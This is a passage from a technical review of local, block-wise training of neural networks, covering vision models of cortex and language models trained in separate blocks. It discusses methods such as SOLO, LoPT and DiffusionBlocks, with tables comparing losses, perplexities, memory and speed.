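Besides widening a layer to give it more capacity, one can give it an easier task. This might avoid some of the damage in cases like the polynomials that need backward feature correction, where the lower layer's task was too complicated for it.

In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023), Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli propose matching the difficulty of each layer's task to what the layer can compute. They wanted to model the early stages of vision in the brain, where cells in area V2 respond to regions about twice as wide as those that cells in area V1 respond to, and V1 supplies most of V2's input. They trained the first two layers of AlexNet separately with the Barlow Twins loss. For the first layer, the loss compared views of 48 × 48 pixels that differed only slightly in position and scale. For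 the second, it compared views of 96 × 96 pixels with larger differences.

They tested the result on recordings from 103 V2 neurons in macaque monkeys. The two-layer model explained 41.7% of the variance in the responses, after allowing for noise in the recordings. An AlexNet trained end to end on labels explained 35.3%, and one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input explained 39.7%. Much of the gain seems to come from the matching. When they trained both layers on the strong distortions usual for end-to-end training, the model did worse than one trained end to end. Changing the size of the views or the strength of the distortions in either layer also made the predictions worse.

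To test object recognition, they froze the two layers and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet labels:

| Measure | Frozen matched layers | Supervised AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy on 17 kinds of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes | 49.2% | 44.3% |
| Agreement with people's errors | 0.211 | 0.165 |

The last row measures how often a network and a person are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would produce. Two people score about 0.43. The network with frozen layers was therefore less accurate on ordinary images but more robust, and its mistakes were more like a person's. The comparison isn't exact, because the two networks also differ in pooling, normalisation and final classifier.

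Parthasarathy and colleagues didn't test whether matched tasks give better recognition than unmatched ones when the layers train separately, but Siddiqui and colleagues tested a version of this in their ResNet-50. They used only colour changes for the first block, added small random crops for the second, and used the full set of distortions for the last two. Accuracy fell significantly, though they think better tuning might have helped. The first block of their network has ten convolutional layers, so it may have less need of an easier task than a single layer of AlexNet does.

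## Language models trained in blocks, 2021 to 2026

Language models also learn without human labels. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text, and each prediction is scored against the token that actually follows. As in supervised image classifiers, every block can train on the same task, but it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of ten or a thousand classes.

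The first tests used models of 6 million parameters. By 2026, researchers had trained models of up to 2 billion parameters in two or four blocks. These models perform almost as well as models trained end to end, but the gap is at least about twice as large with four blocks as with two.

### What the loss of a language model measures

Nearly all of these models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer layer combines information from that position and earlier ones, applies a small fully connected network to the result, and adds the output to its input. After the last layer, a linear map called the output layer scores every token in the vocabulary.

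The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the token that actually came next as the label. A loss of 2.418 nats per token means the model typically gives that token a probability of e^(−2.418), or 8.9%. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is 11.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens. A gap of 0.03 nats raises the perplexity by about 3%, and a gap of 0.062 by 6.4%.

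### A six-million-parameter precedent

In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) trained small transformers on the One Billion Word dataset, giving each block its own linear output layer. To find out how fast local training could be with plenty of processors, they counted the operations that have to happen one after another.

Local training needed about a quarter as many sequential operations as backpropagation to reach an easy target, a loss of 5.0. It needed about half as many for the harder targets of 4.0 and 3.9, but only when neighbouring blocks shared a layer. Like *LoCo*, this version isn't layer-wise.

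No local method reached as low a loss as backpropagation on the same number of training examples. Moon and colleagues list the best validation losses:

| Model | End to end | Overlapping blocks | Two blocks | One layer per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 3.62 | 3.66 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| 6 layers, wider | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.65 | 3.80 |

Laskin and colleagues warned that greedy updates might force layers to learn "features that are only relevant to their local objective". They also found that a locally trained image classifier was worse at memorising random labels than the same network trained end to end, so local training seems to leave some of a network's capacity unused.

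### Models of 125 and 400 million parameters

Moon and colleagues measured the gap in larger models with a more standard training setup. Their smaller model has 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, and the larger has 24 layers and about 400 million. They trained each on educational web text with 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found to use computation efficiently. This came to 2.7 billion tokens for the smaller model and 7.5 billion for the larger. They split each model into one, two or four blocks of equal depth and trained all the blocks at the same time.

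They compared three designs for the auxiliary heads:

- The simple head is a small fully connected network followed by an output layer.
- The transformer head adds one transformer layer in front of that.
- The third design uses transformer heads and also makes the first block predict the token after next.

The table shows how much each design added to the loss on held-out text, always measured at the finished network's real output:

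| Model and blocks | Simple head | Transformer head | Transformer head, first block also predicts two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, two blocks | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125M, four blocks | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400M, two blocks | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400M, four blocks | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

End-to-end training reached a loss of 2.771 nats with the smaller model and 2.418 with the larger. The best four-block model at 400M therefore reached 2.480, and the best two-block model 2.445.

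Two blocks require one cut and four blocks require three. At 400M, the gap per cut with two and four blocks is 0.041 and 0.037 nats for the simple head, 0.032 and 0.025 for the transformer head, and 0.027 and 0.021 for the best design. The total gap therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of cuts, with later cuts adding slightly less. This pattern is rough because it rests on only two values of K.

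With four blocks, the larger model had a smaller gap for all three designs, but with two blocks it had a larger gap for two of the three. The gap therefore clearly tended to shrink with model size only in the four-block models.

The transformer head closed between 22% and 41% of the gap left by the simple head. It also has more parameters and uses more computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether attention itself caused the improvement.

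### Each block predicts almost as well as the last

Moon and colleagues also tracked each block's local loss during training. In the four-block models, the four loss curves nearly coincided. The first block, with only a quarter of the layers, soon predicted the next token almost as well as the whole network, and the later blocks added little. A stronger head lowered all four losses but left them close together.

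In the pattern called "representation myopia", each block acts as a complete next-token predictor and does little to prepare features for the blocks above it. Similarly, linear separability in locally trained image classifiers rose early and then levelled off.

The first block may have discarded information, as in information collapse, or learned distorted features that joint training would have corrected, as in backward feature correction. Either would leave the later blocks with little to add, but the curves alone don't show that either happened. They would flatten somewhat even in a healthy network, because much of the uncertainty about the next word can't be removed by any amount of computation. Stronger evidence of a problem is that the same layers perform better when trained end to end.

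### Predicting two tokens ahead

One remedy for short-sighted blocks is to train them to predict further ahead. In the third design, the first block's head has two branches, one predicting the next token and the other the token after that, and the loss weights them equally. The training text already contains both targets, so the processors don't have to exchange any extra data.

With four blocks at 400M, this reduced the gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats. That improvement is about five times the noise between runs, which Moon and colleagues estimated at about 0.0025 nats by comparing two runs with identical settings. At 125M the improvement was only 0.004 nats, too small to be sure of.

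The same task made the network worse when deeper blocks had to do it too:

| Which blocks predict two tokens ahead | 125M, four blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.078 | +0.075 |
| The first | +0.074 | +0.062 |
| All but the last, less weight on the second token with depth | +0.082 | +0.086 |
| All but the last, equal weights | +0.085 | not run |

The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because the first block has the same loss in both. This comparison is available only for the small model, where adding the task to the deeper blocks raised the gap by 0.011 nats. In the third row, the first block puts three-quarters of its loss weight on the second token, so part of the damage at 400M may come from the first block.

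Moon and colleagues suggest that training early layers to look ahead preserves information that many later layers can use. Near the output, predicting the second token takes capacity from predicting the next one, and few layers remain to turn the extra information into better predictions. Their measurements show this competition. When all the auxiliary heads looked ahead, the next-token loss fell from 3.087 in the first block to 2.929 in the second and 2.858 in the third, as the weight on the second token fell from 75% to 25%. Greater depth could explain some of that improvement, but when the heads were trained only on the next token, the blocks' curves nearly coincided.

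### Why a contrastive loss failed

Löwe and colleagues had trained image blocks to pick out the correct nearby patch from a set of alternatives. Moon and colleagues tried the equivalent for text, in which a block's output at one position had to identify the same block's output at a later position. They split the 125M model into two blocks.

In the first version, the wrong alternatives for the contrastive loss came from other positions in the same text. The blocks solved the task by encoding each token's position and ignoring its content. The contrastive loss fell as low as 0.09 nats, compared with 8.3 for guessing among the 4,096 positions. But the upper block received almost no useful information, and the next-token loss stalled at about 7.3 nats.

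The second version took the wrong alternatives from the same position in other texts, so position alone could not give the answer. It also added an ordinary next-token loss. The blocks then learned to recognise the document, which was enough to identify the right alternative. This network didn't collapse, but its gap with one cut was 0.154 nats, worse than the simple head's gap with three.

Both shortcuts work because a transformer's representations encode a token's position and which text it belongs to. These two ways of choosing alternatives failed, but a better one might still work.

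### Memory, extra computation and limits

When a model is split into four blocks, each processor holds only a quarter of the layers, but the 400M model's peak memory per processor fell by only about half, from 29.2 GiB to between 14.5 and 15.8 GiB. Each processor still has to compute scores for the whole vocabulary for its own local loss. Memory fell less for the 125M model, from 14.5 GiB to between 9.5 and 10.4 GiB.

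With four blocks, the heads also added 57% to 97% more computation to the 125M model, but at most 48% to the 400M model. One transformer head in the small model takes more computation than the three layers it trains. The overhead falls with size because the vocabulary stays the same while the rest of the model grows.

Every method in the comparison trains on the same number of tokens, and the extra computation for local training's heads isn't counted. At 400M, an end-to-end run with the same computation as the best four-block design could process 48% more text, so the gap at equal computation would be wider. Moon and colleagues trained each configuration once. They simulated the blocks rather than running them on separate machines, and they didn't measure training speed.

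### One output layer for every block

In *SOLO*, the method of Yin and colleagues, every auxiliary head predicts through a read-only copy of the full network's output layer from the previous training step, instead of learning its own output layer as is usual. Each head consists of two transformer layers and a learned number that scales its scores.

Only the final block's loss changes the output layer. Earlier blocks receive no error signal from later ones, so the method is still layer-wise, but they learn to produce outputs that the last block's output layer can use. MAN++ also copies weights backward, but from the next block instead of the end of the network.

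SOLO matches only one of the three factors in the gradient that backpropagation sends to a block, the output layer. In a 40-million-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between the local and true gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) rose from 0.32 with random output layers to 0.52 with separately learned ones and 0.70 with the shared copy.

An output layer for 32,000 tokens and a width of 2,048 has about 67 million parameters. Using a copy of this layer that needs no training reduces the number of trainable parameters in the heads.

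### Models of up to two billion parameters

Yin and colleagues trained 24-layer models of 340 million, 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens each, in two or four blocks. They list these perplexities per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, averaged over three runs:

| Model | End to end | Two blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 28.04 | 29.05 (+3.6%) | 31.19 (+11.2%) |
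| 1.3B | 21.61 | 22.29 (+3.1%) | 23.59 (+9.2%) |
| 2B | 20.93 | 21.57 (+3.1%) | 22.21 (+6.1%) |

Models trained in two blocks had an average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice and word-prediction tests at most 0.5 points below that of models trained end to end. With four blocks, the gap was at most 0.9 points. The gap opened in the first 2 billion tokens of training and then stayed almost constant.

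The paper emphasizes that the gap narrows with scale, but models of every size were trained on 15 billion tokens, which is 44 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 7.5 for the largest. A model that is far from fully trained may lose less from being cut into blocks. The clearest sign of this is on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The gap there fell from 2.8 points of perplexity at 1.3B parameters to 0.3 at 2B, but only because the end-to-end model got worse, from 20.0 to 22.7, while the two-block model hardly changed.

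Perplexity on held-out training text can be compared with the results of Moon and colleagues. From 2 billion tokens onward, the gap in these runs stayed within the ranges below, which I convert to nats by taking logarithms.

| Model | Two blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues, 400M, transformer head | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| Moon and colleagues, 400M, first block also predicts two ahead | +0.027 | +0.062 |
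| Yin and colleagues, 340M | +0.029 to +0.032 | +0.076 to +0.087 |
| Yin and colleagues, 1.3B | +0.024 to +0.029 | +0.063 to +0.070 |

The two studies' results are close at similar model sizes, although they used different text, heads and token budgets. In both, the gap more than doubles from two blocks to four, and with four blocks it shrinks as the model grows. Moon and colleagues' heads, which learned their own output layers, did about as well at 400M as SOLO did at 340M, so the comparison doesn't show that SOLO's shared output layer is better.

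In their own experiments, Yin and colleagues found that sharing helps. With two blocks, it closed 29% of the WikiText gap left by separate output layers at 340M and 39% at 1.3B. With four blocks at 340M, it closed 16%.

The later blocks of SOLO's models also add little. In the 1.3B model with four blocks, WikiText perplexity was 28.20 at the first block's head, 24.83 at the second, 24.17 at the third and 23.59 at the output. The second block lowered perplexity by 3.37, while the last two together lowered it by 1.24. Sharing the output layer seems to reduce short-sightedness but not eliminate it.

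### Why sharing helps

To find out what the shared copy contributes, Yin and colleagues trained the 40M model in four blocks with different output layers for the heads. The figures are perplexities after one pass over a larger WikiText collection, where end-to-end training reached 67.1:

| Output layer used by the heads | No transformer layers in the head | Two transformer layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared copy of the final one | 76.2 | 70.1 |
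| Each head learns its own | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| Shared copy, rotated differently for each block | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| One random matrix for all heads | 104.4 | 94.6 |
| A different random matrix for each head | 116.4 | 98.8 |

A rotated copy contains the same information as the original and can express the same predictions, but it requires the numbers in the representation to be arranged differently. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a block starts from the arrangement that suited the previous block's head. If its own head needs another arrangement, the block must use part of its computation to convert the representation. This explains why the rotation did so much harm, and why even a random matrix worked better when all the heads used the same one.

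Sharing the output layer made no consistent difference in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained in four blocks reached 75.03% accuracy with a shared output layer and 75.15% with separate ones, compared with 76.49% when trained end to end. An image classifier usually has fewer classes than numbers in its last representation, so almost any output layer can keep the classes apart. In the language models, the vocabulary was 26 to 85 times larger than the representation, and the placement of tokens mattered much more.

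### What SOLO costs and saves

With two blocks, the heads added 11–13% to the computation per token. With four, they added 38% for the 340M model and 31% for the 2B model. Eight blocks would have added 89% for the 340M model, so the researchers didn't try more than four.

The memory savings depend on how the model is spread over processors. When backpropagation runs through a chain of eight processors, the first has to store activations for eight small batches while it waits for their error signals to return. A SOLO block finishes with each batch before it starts the next. In a test with eight processors, SOLO cut peak activation memory from 17.4 to 2.5 GB. Recomputing activations cut backpropagation's peak to 2.1 GB, but slowed it to about three-quarters of its normal speed.

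The speedup of up to 1.44 times came from a 96-layer model with 12 layers per processor, where one extra head layer is a small addition. On the 24-layer models whose quality Yin and colleagues measured, SOLO ran at only 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of backpropagation when both used small batches of the same size. The quality results and the speed results on fast connections therefore come from different models.

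SOLO's advantage is clearer on slow connections. When the link between two halves of a 24-layer model was limited to 1 gigabit per second, backpropagation lost 51% of its speed and SOLO lost 1.2%. The test ran on a single machine with an artificially slowed link, so how the method behaves across real distances is still unknown. The shared copy doesn't need constant updating. Refreshing it every 50 steps changed perplexity by at most 0.4%, and refreshing it every 200 steps raised perplexity by 3%.

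### Adapting a model that already works

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Local Learning*, applied local losses to post-training, in which developers adapt an existing language model to follow instructions or solve particular problems. Their method, LoPT, splits the model in half. The upper half learns from the new task. The lower half has a small head that reconstructs the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer), and its local loss is the squared error of that reconstruction.

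The LoPT experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, LoPT used 23–36% less memory than end-to-end training and ran faster in every setup. Its average score over seven benchmarks was 0.2 to 7.2 points higher. With reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for correct answers, the two methods scored about the same.

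LoPT's largest gain over end-to-end training comes mostly from losing less of the model's existing ability. Training Llama-3.1-8B end to end on general instructions cut its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 69.7% to 46.6%, while training it with LoPT raised the score to 72.1%. The average over the seven benchmarks was 64.9% before training, 57.9% after end-to-end training and 65.1% after LoPT. A method that changes less of the model keeps more of what it could already do, and most of these benchmarks measure abilities the new data didn't teach.

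Shi and colleagues also compared several ways of treating the lower half. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematical examples:

| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.5% | 83.5% |
| End to end | 70.2% | 86.8% |
| Lower half frozen | 69.5% | 85.9% |
| Lower half reconstructs embeddings (LoPT) | 70.7% | 87.2% |
| Same, in four blocks | 70.2% | 85.6% |
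| Lower half predicts the next token | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Freezing the lower half was less than a point worse than end-to-end training. Joint training on vast amounts of text had already fitted the original model's lower half to the layers above, so it was close to an optimal lower block. The local loss only has to keep it that way, whereas in pretraining it has to produce a good lower half from random weights. Moon and colleagues point out that the reconstruction loss couldn't do that, because its target embeddings would also be random and contain no information about language.

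In the last row, next-token prediction ruined the model, although it is the loss that works best for pretraining in blocks. It pushed the lower half to turn its output into predictions, while the upper half had been trained on a different kind of input. Even when the next-token loss was added to the reconstruction loss at 1% of its normal weight, the average was 68.6%.

Small differences in these scores are hard to interpret. Random changes of two parts in ten million to the weights of the first 14 layers moved the average by half a point, a large part of LoPT's 1.2-point advantage over freezing. Shi and colleagues also state that LoPT doesn't aim at the same optimum as end-to-end training, since it deliberately leaves out the task's gradient for the lower half.

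### Blocks that each remove some of the noise

Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, changed the task so that the blocks can be trained independently. They borrowed the idea from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

To train a diffusion model, one takes a clean example y, adds noise of a chosen strength σ, and asks the network to recover y. The loss at one noise level doesn't depend on how well the network does at another, because the noisy input comes from the true example and not from the network's previous step. Shing and colleagues therefore divide the range of noise levels among the blocks. Block b minimises

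L_b(θ_b) = average of w(σ) · loss( f_b(x, y + σε), y )

over the noise levels in its range. Here x is the information the model may use, such as the preceding text, y represents the answer, ε is random noise, and w(σ) is a weight. No block needs another block's output, so unlike in the methods above, a block doesn't even have to wait for the forward pass of earlier ones.

When the finished network runs, the blocks work in order from the noisiest range to the cleanest. Each one guesses the answer, and the current estimate z moves part of the way towards the guess:

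new z = z + (Δσ/σ) · (guess − z)

Suppose z is 3 at noise level 2, the block guesses 1, and the next level is 0.5. Then Δσ/σ is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the new z is 3 + 0.75 × (1 − 3) = 1.5. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would move the estimate away from the guess.)

### Whether the block losses add up

For the diffusion objective, they do. The loss of the whole model is an average over all noise levels. If the blocks' ranges have equal probability, it is the average of the B block losses, where B is the number of blocks:

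L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_B) / B

Each term depends only on its own block's parameters, so minimising every term separately also minimises the total. Ordinary layer-wise training lacks this property, because the second block's loss also depends on the first block.

Shing and colleagues show the same for masked diffusion, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens. Training hides a growing share of the tokens, and each block handles an equal part of this process. The block losses then sum exactly to the full loss. In practice, Shing and colleagues give neighbouring blocks slightly overlapping ranges, which smooths the transitions but makes the sum inexact.

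However, the total is the objective of a different network, because the original masked-diffusion model used all 12 of its layers at every stage, while the converted one uses only the four layers of the block assigned to that stage. The best converted model could therefore be worse than the best original, but in the experiment it was better, with 1.45 bits per character against 1.56 on a standard text dataset. Shing and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that blocks gain from specialising. Image models trained in two blocks did better than those trained end to end, but models trained in six did worse because each block had too few layers.

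For models that predict the next token, the block losses don't add up to the original objective. Shing and colleagues converted a 12-layer model into four blocks, each of which removes noise from the representation of the next token. The losses measure how well the blocks denoise, and their sum doesn't give the probability the finished model assigns to a text. Without that probability, the usual perplexity can't be calculated, and the model can't be compared on that measure with those of Moon and colleagues.

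Instead they generated text and compared it with human writing using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of texts are (higher is better). The converted model scored 0.71 on One Billion Word, against 0.50 for end-to-end training, and 0.82 on a collection of web pages, against 0.85. The comparison isn't quite even, because the end-to-end model chose its words with some randomness while the converted model always chose the most likely word.

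The block losses also don't measure how well a block handles errors from the previous one. In training, every block after the first receives the true answer with random noise added. In use, it receives the previous block's output, and if that block favoured the wrong word, the error doesn't look like random noise.
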